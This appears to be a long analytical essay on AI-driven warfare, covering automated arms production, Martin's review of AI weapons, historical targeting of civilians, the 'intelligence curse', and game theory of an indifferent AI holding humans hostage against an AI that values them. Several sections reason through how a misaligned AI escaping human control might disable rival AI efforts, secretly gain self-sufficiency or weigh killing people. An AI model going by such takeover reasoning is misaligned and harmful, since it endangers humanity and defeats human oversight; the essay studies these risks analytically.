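Over two years, the faster-growing country builds only about one and a half times as many drones as the slower one. Each side's existing weapons would therefore matter more than its growth rate in a short war, but the growth rate would decide almost everything in a ten-year arms race. The value of a head start also depends on the growth rate. Binder notes that a country two years ahead would produce four times as much if output doubles every year. If output doubles every two years, it would produce only twice as much.

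Building weapons slows growth because weapons, unlike robots that build factories, don't add to next year's output. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting only half of its output would double every 20 months. The other half could go to its people or to weapons. A government preparing for a distant war would therefore do best to build factories first and weapons last, so its rivals might see only an industrial boom until quite late.

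Growth would also start slowly. If AI able to do every job arrived today, there would be almost no robots for it to operate, and the machine tools for making robots are scarce too. Binder expects the first doubling of economic output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. Robot production could reach tens of millions a year within a few years.

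The one-year figure is better supported than most numbers in this subject because it rests on detailed data about a real economy. But it assumes AI that can do essentially all the work, which today's AI can't. Binder also considers a weaker assumption, in which people still have to do one task in 20. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The arithmetic seems right, but it assumes that people can move freely into the remaining jobs, and a missing skill could delay a particular weapon for years.

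The figure could also be too low. Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, and Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion. A superintelligence would presumably find better methods, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much faster they would be.

### What would slow the doubling

Energy is the most obvious limit on industrial growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, while coal and gas would last much longer. Burning these fuels would damage the climate before they ran out, so a careful government would switch to solar and nuclear power and accept slower growth. A government at war might not, and the heat and spread of its industry could threaten people far from any battle.

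Minerals look less restrictive overall. Mining makes up only about 1% of economic output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. But shortages of particular materials and parts can limit production of particular weapons. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, describe a carbon fiber plant that could raise Russia's output of Shahed-type attack drones by 78% by 2029. For humanoid robots, the scarce part is the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A surge in demand could raise that supply 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

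An automated arms industry might not need many humanoids, however. *Toward deep automation* argues that machines making more machines need not involve large numbers of robots building robots, and criticizes the idea of simply replacing factory workers with humanoids. If specialized machinery did most of the work, a shortage of reducers would matter less, but construction time would still matter. A large factory takes six to nine months to build in China under favorable conditions, but more than two years in most Western countries.

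The effect of losing access to chips is harder to judge. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate, but this finding doesn't cover a country that can't buy chips at any price. A war between the United States and China could well begin over Taiwan and cut off the supply of advanced chips made there. A country that lost this supply could perhaps keep making simple drones, but it would struggle to add the computing power to direct them.

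Input-output tables are a poor guide to wartime transport because they record freight as a service that industries buy at peacetime prices. In a war, ore, parts and finished weapons would have to travel by railways and sea lanes that the enemy was trying to cut. Drones that couldn't be shipped within range of their targets would be of no use, however many had been built.

The enemy would attack the factories too. If an economy doubles every year, an enemy that destroys half of its capacity each year will stop it growing. If it doubles every two years, destroying about 29% a year is enough. Exponential growth is therefore more plausible before a war than during one, unless one side can protect its industry. A long war is then less likely to become steadily more destructive, but each side would also have a reason to attack the other's industry early, along with the power stations and ports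 that civilians depend on.

### New kinds of weapons

More drones would mean more of a familiar kind of war, but AI might also help create weapons that kill in ways no army has used on a large scale. Martin's review, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published on November 6, 2024, asks nine questions about each of eight military technologies. The questions include how soon AI could contribute, whether anyone could defend against the result, and whether it could be more destructive than a nuclear war. Martin considers only catastrophes that result from human decisions, so the review doesn't cover an AI that fights for its own goals.

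| Technology | When Martin expected the danger | Worse than a nuclear war? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Within 5 years | Yes, potentially |
| Cyberattacks | Within 5 years | No, unless the world is very heavily automated |
| Faster weapons research | After more than 5 years | Probably not by itself |
| Autonomous drones | After more than 5 years | Possible but unlikely |
| AI in strategic command | After more than 5 years | Probably not |
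| Improved nuclear weapons | In 10 to 30 years | Plausibly |
| Nanotechnology (molecule-sized machines) | In 10 to 30 years | Plausibly far worse |
| Weapons in orbit | In 10 to 30 years | Plausibly far worse |

Martin considered biological weapons and cyberattacks the nearest dangers because they depend more on software and knowledge than on new factories. The forecast about cyberattacks has held up well. In 2026, as Binder recounts, the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the company's models had become so good at hacking. Martin thought that cyberattacks alone would kill fewer people than a nuclear war, except in a very heavily automated world. A war between AI powers would probably take place in such a world.

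Biological weapons are the clearest route of the eight to killing most of humanity, because a disease can outlast the fighting. But they are a strange choice for a government that wants to win a war, because a pathogen that infects everyone is useless for taking territory and may kill the attacker's own people. Martin acknowledges this but points out that the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program anyway.

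Autonomous drones and automated weapons research would add to destruction mainly through scale. Martin thought drones could kill more people than nuclear weapons only in huge numbers, and that slow progress in robotics was the main obstacle. If robots improved faster than expected, drones and automated research would rank higher among the means of destruction. The growth in drone production since 2024 is some evidence for ranking them higher, though most of the drones still depend on human pilots.

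Martin combines several of these technologies in a scenario called the "60 Second War". The United States and China both believe that a lead of a few months in AI could bring permanent dominance. They automate their economies and weapons research, and mass-produce new weapons almost as fast as they can design them. Attack improves faster than defense, so neither side is sure it could retaliate after a surprise strike. China invades Taiwan and the United States defends it. Swarms of drones release biological weapons, and cyberattacks disable infrastructure. AI systems make decisions too fast for people to recall their forces. After conventional attacks have killed many civilians, one side starts deliberately targeting the other's population. The war badly damages the biosphere, and the survivors live in small groups that struggle to find food.

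Martin rates the scenario 4 out of 10 for plausibility and 9 out of 10 for severity, where 10 would mean certain existential catastrophe. Martin says the scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement", and a 4 does not mean a 40% chance. The 9 reflects an assumption more than a finding, because Martin made the war far worse than a nuclear one "by specification". The plausibility score depends on what Martin calls an "irrational" decision to develop such weapons at all. A companion scenario, in which a false alarm leads NATO and Russia into a nuclear war without any new superweapons, scores 5 for plausibility and 7 for severity.

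The scenario is more useful for showing which assumptions it depends on. Automated factories and weapons worse than nuclear ones would both have to exist, and both governments would have to be willing to use those weapons on populations. If AI powers had the factories but not the new weapons, the war could still be terrible, but its worst effects would probably come from existing nuclear weapons.

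### Would robot armies spare lives?

Scharre questions the hope that war will become less deadly if robots do the fighting and fewer soldiers are near the battlefield. He gives the example of the Gatling gun, an early rapid-fire weapon from the American Civil War. Its inventor, Richard Gatling, thought that a gun that did the work of many soldiers would let armies shrink and so save lives. Instead, armies added rapid-fire guns to the soldiers they already had, and war became much deadlier.

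The Gatling gun is a good warning, but it is only one case. Automatic fire was not the only cause of the slaughter in the First World War, and artillery probably killed more soldiers than machine guns did. Unlike a Gatling gun, an autonomous drone may not need a crew. Robots could replace most soldiers, and in that respect Gatling's hope is more realistic now than it was then. But his hope was for soldiers, and a robot army would not protect people whose city is the battlefield. A government with cheap robots can also fight in more places at once.

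The case for precision weapons is more relevant to bystanders. In the Second World War, bomber crews who could not reliably hit a factory often bombed the city around it. A crew that can hit the factory no longer has that reason to destroy the city. Martin similarly argues that AI could allow more exact and proportionate strikes.

Recent wars give this argument only limited support. The American-led coalition against the Islamic State relied heavily on guided bombs and described its air campaign as extremely precise. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq and reported in 2017 that one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. A guided bomb can hit the intended building and still kill a family if the intelligence about who was inside was wrong. Unguided bombs would very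 likely have killed more people, but Khan and Gopal's work shows that accurate weapons are not enough to protect civilians. AI might help by checking targets better than tired analysts do, or it might repeat the same mistake across thousands of targets.

Accuracy also does not protect civilians whom an attacker wants to hit. A United Nations commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. The drones carried cameras, so their operators could see whom they were attacking.

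Even if operators are careful, cheap weapons could cancel the benefit of accurate ones. If AI halved the number of civilians killed in an average strike, but automated factories allowed ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians would die.

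## Would people still be military targets if no one needed their labor?

Accurate weapons protect civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them, and for most of history attackers did not. According to *Fireside Friday, December 8, 2023* (2023), a post on military historian Bret Devereaux's blog ACOUP, the norm that war concerns only combatants is fairly new. In the oldest kind of warfare, civilians were often the main target because attackers aimed to drive a rival group away. Industrial war added another motive, since dead or homeless people cannot make weapons. Full automation would remove that motive but might leave others.

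### Why armies attack civilians

Civilians help a war effort by making weapons, running the railways and, in some cases, later becoming soldiers. In guerrilla wars they hide and feed the fighters. Public support also keeps a government in the war. Strategists distinguish attacks on an enemy's means of fighting (counterforce) from attacks on what the enemy values, such as its cities and people (countervalue). When people are both the workforce and the voters, a single raid on them can be both kinds of attack.

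In Britain's bombing of Germany, for example, the Air Ministry ordered bomber crews in February 1942 to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. A few weeks later Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, estimated what this might achieve. A bomber flew about 14 missions before it was lost and would carry about three tons of bombs each time, or roughly 40 tons in all. German raids on Britain suggested that each ton made 100 to 200 people homeless. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs fell on built-up areas, those 200,000 tons would be enough to destroy the homes of 20 to 40 million people. About 22 million Germans, roughly a third of the population, lived in the 58 largest towns.

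Allied bombing killed roughly 300,000 to 600,000 German civilians, but German arms production still roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944. Production might have grown faster without the bombing, so the raids may have had some effect, but much less than Lindemann had hoped. American commanders used a similar argument about workers in Japan. They defended the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, which killed about 100,000 people in one night, partly by arguing that families made war parts in small workshops at home.

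Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analyzed interstate wars between 1816 and 2003 and found that states tend to target civilians in two situations. The first is a long war of attrition, in which a government becomes desperate to win and to reduce its own losses, as with Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War. The second is a war of conquest. An attacker who wants to annex territory may kill or drive out the people living there because they could resist now or rebel later.

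Valentino, Huth and Croco's *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006) found similar results for interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. States intentionally killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars, and when they had expansive aims. The paper concludes that states kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage war production. It found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians, even when both sides had signed.

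The researchers disagree about democracies. Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War*, finds that desperate democracies are especially likely to target civilians, while Valentino and colleagues find no evidence that the type of government explains the killing. They also use different measures. Downes records only whether a state victimized civilians, and leaves out states judged unable to do so, whereas Valentino and colleagues estimate how many civilians each state killed on purpose. They agree about attrition and conquest, which matter more for AI powers.

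*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. The risk was much greater when local people actively supported the guerrillas, or when the guerrillas seriously threatened the government. Political Violence at a Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (2012) quotes Valentino explaining that guerrillas can hide, but the civilians who support them are "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal." A government that can't catch the guerrillas may therefore attack the population, which Mao compared to the sea that guerrillas swim in like fish.

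Cruelty to civilians sometimes works as a military strategy. In the Boer War of 1899–1902, British forces burned farms and moved families into camps, where tens of thousands of people died, most of them children. Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* uses that war to study when indiscriminate violence can defeat an insurgency. A superintelligence that chose its methods only by results would have no reason to rule out such violence.

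*Civilized Barbarism* points out that most research on harm to civilians leaves out colonial wars. In many of those wars, a much stronger power wanted land and had little use for the people on it. Such wars are probably the closest historical match to a war in which an AI power no longer needs human workers.

### If machines did all the work

The hopeful argument about automation has four steps:

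1. Machines do all the fighting, manufacturing and planning.
2. People therefore add nothing to a belligerent's military strength.
3. A belligerent attacks people only to weaken its enemy.
4. It therefore has no reason to attack people, and any weapon it uses on them is wasted.

The argument works well for soldiers and factory workers. If a tank factory employs nobody, bombing the nearest housing estate won't reduce the supply of tanks. Automation would also weaken one part of the desperation Downes describes. A government that fights with robots has fewer of its own soldiers to save, so it has less reason to shorten a war by starving the enemy's cities.

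Partial automation could have the opposite effect, leaving fewer kinds of work worth attacking but putting the people who do that work in more danger. In Binder's weaker case, where people still do one task in 20, each worker could eventually support 20 times as much output as before. If nobody could replace them, killing 1,000 of these workers would damage production as much as killing 20,000 would have before automation.

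Armies would still have a motive to kill people who shelter guerrillas, even if automation made those people's labor unnecessary. A government with a robot army might still face human rebels, who need food and hiding places. Machines can hide among civilians too. In June 2025 Ukraine concealed 117 drones in wooden cabins on trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at air bases. De Waal's *From the Colonial War Handbooks* quotes the French colonel Roger Trinquier, who wanted armies to evacuate everyone from guerrilla areas and destroy the houses, food crops and anything else that guerrillas could use. An AI guerrilla force would need electricity, computers and repair shops instead of crops. An army that followed Trinquier's advice against such a force would destroy things that civilians also need, even if no civilian had helped the guerrillas.

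A superintelligence might be better at telling rebels from their neighbors, which would make indiscriminate killing less useful. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that weak armies kill civilians partly because commanders lose control of desperate soldiers and can't use force selectively. But Chae also argues that a more capable army is no safer for civilians if the government has a strategic or ideological reason to harm them. Robots don't panic or take revenge unless someone builds them to, but they may be unable to refuse an order to massacre people.

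### Reasons that have nothing to do with labor

People who do no work for the war may still control the AI that fights it. If a president or an electorate can order the machines to stop, an enemy may try to frighten them into doing so. Automation could make attacks on the population more attractive, because a country can replace its robots and may be able to bury its factories, which would make attacks on them less effective, but it can't replace the citizens it loses. Such attacks would kill people even if they failed to end the war, and they might well fail, since bombing did not make German civilians force their government to surrender in the Second World War.

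Human control may also fade without anyone deciding to give it up. Hendrycks and colleagues describe economies and armies that become so dependent on AI that switching it off would be ruinous, until people are "passengers in an autonomous economy." Terrorizing people is pointless if they no longer control their economy or army. But an enemy would hold back for this reason only if it knew they had lost control, and few governments would admit it.

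This complicates one proposal for arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, because human judgment has helped to avert nuclear war. Keeping people in control would also give an enemy a reason to coerce them. The proposal still seems like a good one, because people who can surrender can also agree to a ceasefire, while a population that controls nothing has no way to stop the war.

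People could be dangerous to an AI fighting for its own goals. Humans who made one superintelligence could make another with different goals, and they could also cut cables or blow up substations. But the AI could prevent this without killing billions of people. Only a few companies can carry out each step in making advanced chips, so destroying a handful of factories would delay a rival AI for years. The AI might prefer that, or close surveillance, to a war against everyone. Mass killing would be more tempting if the AI couldn't tell who was dangerous, a problem governments also have with guerrillas.

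Land may be the most durable motive for attacking people. If an AI power wants a valley for mines or solar panels, it makes no difference whether the people who live there can work. Their labor may even have protected them, since conquerors have often kept people alive to tax them, conscript them or make them work. A conqueror with robots would lose those reasons for restraint but might still want the land. Step 3 of the hopeful argument leaves this out because it covers only attacks meant to weaken an enemy. Downes's evidence on conquest suggests that states also attack people to have the territory without them.

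### When a government no longer needs its own people

People's labor gives enemies a reason to attack them, but it also gives their own government a reason to protect them. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the position of those in power. AI that replaces human labor would remove the first reason and probably weaken the second. They call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse.

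Drago and Laine compare the effect of AI to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil gains little from building schools. They expect AI's effect to be stronger, because oil runs out and someone still has to pump it, while AI could keep improving and replace soldiers and officials too. They point out that leaders today need people to have an economy or a military.

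The essays are mostly about peacetime, but the same incentives would affect protection in war. Suppose enemy drones are approaching both a city and a data center that runs the government's army, and the government has too few interceptor missiles to defend both. If the city's people supply its taxes and soldiers, losing them would cripple the war effort. But if the data center provides the revenue and the fighting force instead, a government that cares only about power will defend the data center. It will also spend less on shelters and be slower to accept a peace that would save its citizens but require giving up some territory. People in the city could die because nobody defended them, even if the enemy had no wish to kill them.

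In an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine imagine a world of states fighting with increasingly dangerous AI while "feeling little need to care for collateral damage to humans." That is a conjecture about incentives with no data behind it, and the evidence from oil states is mixed, since rulers with the same kind of income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

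Eibl and Hertog think the threat of revolt explains much of the difference, because it persuaded rulers such as Oman's to pay for public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this would still work after automation, because governments could use AI to detect nearly every threat and autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. They also borrow an example from MacInnes and colleagues to show how new technology can change which kinds of society compete best. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors had the best arms and dominated the battlefield. Iron later equipped whole armies, power became less concentrated, and economic inequality fell. Advanced AI might be more like bronze if only a few states and companies can afford to build it, although cheap drones are already more like iron.

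Norway is a more hopeful example. It saved its oil money in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found the oil. One reader of the essays rejected the usual account of the resource curse because Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much, which is a fair criticism of the analogy. Another problem is that many governments already spend heavily on people who will never work again, such as pensioners, though pensioners vote and most officials have family ties to them. The intelligence curse is therefore most convincing for governments that no longer depend on voters or never did.

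AI could make that escape easier. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, and so would no longer need human supporters to seize power. In one of the stories by Critch and Tsimerman, people lose influence without a coup. Robots become legal persons and do almost all the work. Humans become a minority of both consumers and voters, and have little power even if they all vote together.

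This slower process is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI becomes more capable than people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe a society sliding toward catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people would notice the process and organize against it, perhaps well before AI could replace them, and that this could slow or reverse it.

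Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but resistance would not necessarily keep them safe. If it succeeded early, governments would still answer to their citizens when a war came. If it became an armed revolt against a state with a robot army, the state would be fighting guerrillas with wide popular support. Valentino and colleagues found mass killing most likely under those conditions, and this state would lose no workers or taxpayers by killing its people.

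In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine also consider the reply that AI will make everyone so rich that governments can easily afford to look after people. They accept that abundance would soften the effects, but argue that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. The reply is weakest in war, because a state that fears defeat will not regard any of its resources as spare, however rich it is.

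### While AI still needs workers

For now, AI can't survive without people, and an undated post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that this gives it a strong reason not to kill them. The post responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. If everyone died in a society like today's, the AI would probably die too, because people run the power stations and replace broken parts. The graphics processors in data centers last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in history. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

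A superintelligence might work out how to do all this itself. The post argues that it couldn't be sure it had succeeded without practice, and that people would notice an AI learning to make chips or maintain a grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or enslave the necessary workers, but they are spread across many countries and companies. An AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seize power by killing everyone.

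One reader complained that the post made little effort to think from the AI's point of view and so missed obvious ways around some of these problems. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how much longer. That view is reasonable, because the argument makes a sudden massacre by today's AI very implausible but has little bearing on an AI with a few years to prepare and many more robots.

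War weakens the argument because noticing an AI's preparations is a safeguard only if people are alarmed by them. A government at war might order its AI to learn chipmaking and grid repair as fast as possible, in case the enemy killed the experts. The AI would then practice openly, with official help.

The other weakness is that an AI power's dependence on human workers protects only its own workers, and perhaps those in neutral countries that supply it. The enemy's engineers would still be targets. Even shared suppliers might not be safe in a short war. If a belligerent's processors last six years and their ages are evenly spread, about a sixth of them will wear out each year. After two years without replacements, it would still have two-thirds of its computing power. It could therefore destroy the chip industry that both sides relied on and hope to win before its own machines failed. Many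 power stations, however, would stop working much sooner without their staff.

### Who would still want to attack people

A state's motive to attack civilians would depend largely on how its enemy was governed. It could hope to break the will of voters in a democracy that still controlled its AI. Killing the citizens of a dictator with a loyal robot army would achieve much less, because the dictator might not need them or listen to them. Attacking the few people in command would make more sense, although people living near their bunkers would be in danger. A state that wanted to annex land would have a motive to remove the inhabitants whoever governed them.

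Smaller human groups would probably keep the strongest motive to attack populations. A company or armed movement that can't defeat a state's robots may still be able to attack its cities, for example with a pathogen, and can use that threat to bargain. The group also has to live somewhere, so a state hunting it would still have a reason to attack the people around it, whether or not they had chosen to shelter it.

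A misaligned AI's motives would change as it became self-sufficient. At first it would need many people and see a few of them as threats. Once robots could maintain its power supply and make its chips, it would no longer need anyone, but people might still be able to build a rival AI. The danger to humanity as a whole would probably be greatest if the AI stopped needing people while it still saw them as a threat. If it had already become too strong for them to challenge by then, it would have less reason to attack them, though it might still want their land.

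Two AI systems that had both escaped human control would have the least reason to attack people to hurt each other. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, thinks machines could eventually push people off the battlefield, but warns that human populations might remain among the targets. People might also die without being targets. Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* reports that in Downes's data, the share of civilian deaths that were unintended rose from 17% between 1823 and 1900 to 59% in the wars since 1990.

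## Could people be held hostage against an AI that values them?

An enemy could coerce an AI by threatening to kill people, but only if the AI cared about them. Hostages don't need to work, fight or control weapons to be useful to the enemy, so full automation would not end this danger.

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, considers whether people could compete with AI that does not share their values. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. People would carry out these strategies with their own AI systems. If the assumption were true, people who began with 99% of the world's resources could expect to keep about 99%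 of the influence, and a few hostile AIs would not be a disaster. Christiano told a reader that he meant it as something to assume for the purpose of an argument, and the post lists ways it could fail.

One of these is human fragility. People need food, clean air and protection from disease, but machines do not. An indifferent AI could therefore threaten to release a plague or ruin the environment, and an AI that had to keep people alive could not copy the strategy, because neither disaster would hurt its rival much. Another is value-sensitive bargaining, in which the deal two parties reach depends on their values as well as their strength. A party that dreads something its rival can easily do may have to settle for less. The third is recklessness. If a new weapon would double its owner's power but had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, an AI that valued people would probably not build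 it, while an indifferent one might.

Hostage-taking was one of Christiano's worries, but it may not have been the main one. In the discussion below the post, he said he was particularly concerned that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### A threat in numbers

A small example shows when a threat against people would work. The attacker, an indifferent AI, demands some power stations and threatens to release a pathogen if the defender refuses. The defender is an AI that values the people it protects. The numbers are invented, and they measure each side's gains and losses by its own values.

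| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The defender concedes | +10 | −10 |
| The defender refuses, and the attacker does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The defender refuses, and the attacker releases the pathogen | −4 | −100 |

Let *q* be the chance that the attacker would release the pathogen after a refusal. The defender loses 100*q* on average if it refuses and 10 if it concedes, so it should concede if *q* is above 10%. If it valued the same lives at 1,000 instead of 100, it should concede if *q* is above 1%, so the more an AI values people, the less credible a threat has to be to make it concede.

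This argument assumes that conceding would keep people safe. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, points out that a threat works only if the victim believes that complying will prevent the harm. Suppose the defender counts a release of the pathogen as a loss of 100 and conceding as a loss of 10. If the attacker would release it 50% of the time after a refusal and 45% of the time after a concession, conceding would prevent an average loss of only 5, which is less than the 10 the defender would give up.

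It is less obvious why the attacker would carry out the threat. *Credible Commitments* explains that keeping a promise leaves you worse off when the promise has worked, whereas carrying out a threat leaves you worse off when the threat has failed. Once the defender has refused, the attacker loses 4 by releasing the pathogen and gains nothing. An attacker that cared only about this dispute would therefore be bluffing, unless it had built an automatic release system that it couldn't switch off. The threat could also be credible if the attacker expected more disputes in which a reputation for carrying out threats would be worth more than 4. An attacker that wanted people dead anyway, perhaps to take their land, could easily make a credible threat but would struggle to convince anyone that it would spare those people in return for a concession.

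Now suppose that the attacker has made the release automatic, and let *p* be the chance that the defender concedes. The attacker can expect to gain

10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 4

This is positive only if *p* is above about 29%. If the defender were known to refuse three-quarters of all threats, an attacker would expect to lose by making one. But the 4 includes any harm the plague does to the attacker. If an indifferent AI lost only 1 by releasing it, it would expect to gain from the threat if the defender gave in more than 9% of the time.

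Always refusing is therefore a bet on how many attackers it will deter. If always conceding brings one demand, the defender loses 10. By always refusing, the defender loses less on average only if the chance that an attacker makes the threat anyway and carries it out is below one in ten. If giving in once would bring five such demands, the defender would lose 50 by conceding, and refusing would be better as long as that chance was below one in two.

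The policy could be wise beforehand and still turn out terribly. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes the strategy that is best in advance from the one that turns out best. If an attacker with an automatic release system ignores the policy, the defender will lose 100 by keeping to it and only 10 by abandoning it. But if attackers expect the defender to abandon it then, the policy won't deter them.

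### Nuclear hostages and human shields

Nuclear deterrence also depends on threats to people, but both sides make them. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes the balance of terror as a modern version of exchanging hostages. Rulers who distrusted each other once handed over hostages to guarantee a promise. Missiles let each country hold the other's population hostage while those people stay at home.

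Schelling thought this balance was stable only if neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. He therefore cared more about protecting weapons than about protecting people. He reckoned that 200 bombers that were safe from attack could be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving. He regarded a weapon that could kill only civilians as defensive, because its owner would gain nothing by using it first.

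This reasoning fails if only one side has people it values. The defender can't answer a threat to its cities by threatening the attacker's. It can threaten data centers, power stations and robot factories, but the attacker needs those to fight. Any weapon that could destroy them would also be useful for a surprise attack, so the attacker might strike first. Schelling's stable arrangement requires each side to have something precious besides its weapons, and an indifferent AI may have nothing like that.

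The two sides also lose a way to make promises believable. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling recalls that ancient despots drank wine from the same glass, which reassured them because poison would have killed them both. A plague that only one side can catch doesn't provide that reassurance.

An attacker would still have some reason to keep its hostages alive while bargaining. In 1962 US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed aiming at Soviet forces instead of cities, to give the Soviet Union a strong reason to spare American cities. Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that under this strategy a live city was an asset and a hostage, and so could be used to influence the enemy.

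Human shields are a closer match to the one-sided case. *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* contrasts them with deterrence, which threatens the enemy's people in a future war. Someone who uses human shields usually endangers their own people in a present one. Captives can also be used as shields. Genghis Khan is said to have made women, children and old men walk ahead of his army, and North Korean and Chinese forces reportedly housed prisoners of war near targets to discourage bombing. More recently, Syrian government soldiers made children stand at the windows of a bus on the way to raid the children's own village, according to a UN report described in *Chink in the Armor*. The soldiers were counting on the villagers not to shoot at their own families. Gordon and Perugini (2017) recount reports from 2016 that Islamic State was driving hundreds of civilians into Mosul to use as shields.

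An indifferent AI could do the same by building its data centers under hospitals and apartment blocks. An AI that valued all people equally would hesitate to bomb them, even if everyone inside lived under enemy rule. It could not protect its own data centers this way, because the indifferent AI would bomb them regardless of who was there. As Schelling says of drivers who try to frighten each other into giving way, threats of damage don't work against "an unmanned vehicle."

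Human shields may offer less protection when the attacker doesn't know who they are. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) ran five experiments in which 2,204 people judged whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if doing so would also kill a bystander. Few endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was. These were humans judging an imaginary case, but an AI that learned its values from human judgments might also be less protective of people it couldn't identify.

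### Can the defender escape the threat?

An AI that doesn't care about people must still care about something, or it would have no reason to make demands. It needs computers, electricity and factories to get what it wants, and the defender can threaten those. Suppose that, because of retaliation, the attacker would lose 30 instead of 4 by carrying out its threat. It would then gain from making the threat, on average, only if the defender conceded more than 75% of the time. A plague would also set back an AI that still needed human workers.

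This is a good reply for the near future, but an AI with capable robots and copies of itself in many hidden places would have less to fear from retaliation or a plague.

Shelters could reduce what the defender stands to lose. If they saved nine people in ten, the loss from the pathogen would fall from 100 to 10, and the defender would lose no more by refusing than by conceding, even if the attacker were certain to release it. Schelling was pessimistic about protecting cities against nuclear weapons because nobody can hide Chicago or bury it in a blast-proof cavern. A fully automated industry could build far more shelters than the United States could in his time. But billions of people would need filtered air and stored food for as long as the pathogen remained dangerous.

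A shelter for 10,000 people would be much easier to build, and might be enough to prevent human extinction. But it could leave everyone outside worse off than having no shelter. If the defender cared mainly about the survival of the species, it would no longer have much reason to concede, and the attacker might carry out its threat against the rest of humanity.

The defender could instead commit itself to ignoring all threats. This works only if the attacker learns of the commitment and believes it before making one of its own. An AI that took orders from people would have trouble convincing anyone, because frightened people could order it to give in. In reply to Christiano, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, raised the related problem that an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that pursues what they truly want, especially if unaligned AIs are around to exploit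 those mistakes. Keeping AI under human control therefore conflicts with making it hard to blackmail.

Refusing to give in to threats could also provoke the harm it is meant to prevent. Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, warns that extortionists might punish agents that refuse, to deter others from adopting the same policy. Because the defender cares most about people, an extortionist would punish it by harming them.

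### A harmless thing to threaten

Baumann suggests giving the attacker something else to threaten. In his example, Alice wants to avoid being murdered by extortionists, so she makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She is as likely to give in as before, but if she refuses, the worst result is a harmless metal sphere. Preventing the sphere is called a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing the idea in 2016 and Baumann with naming it a year later.

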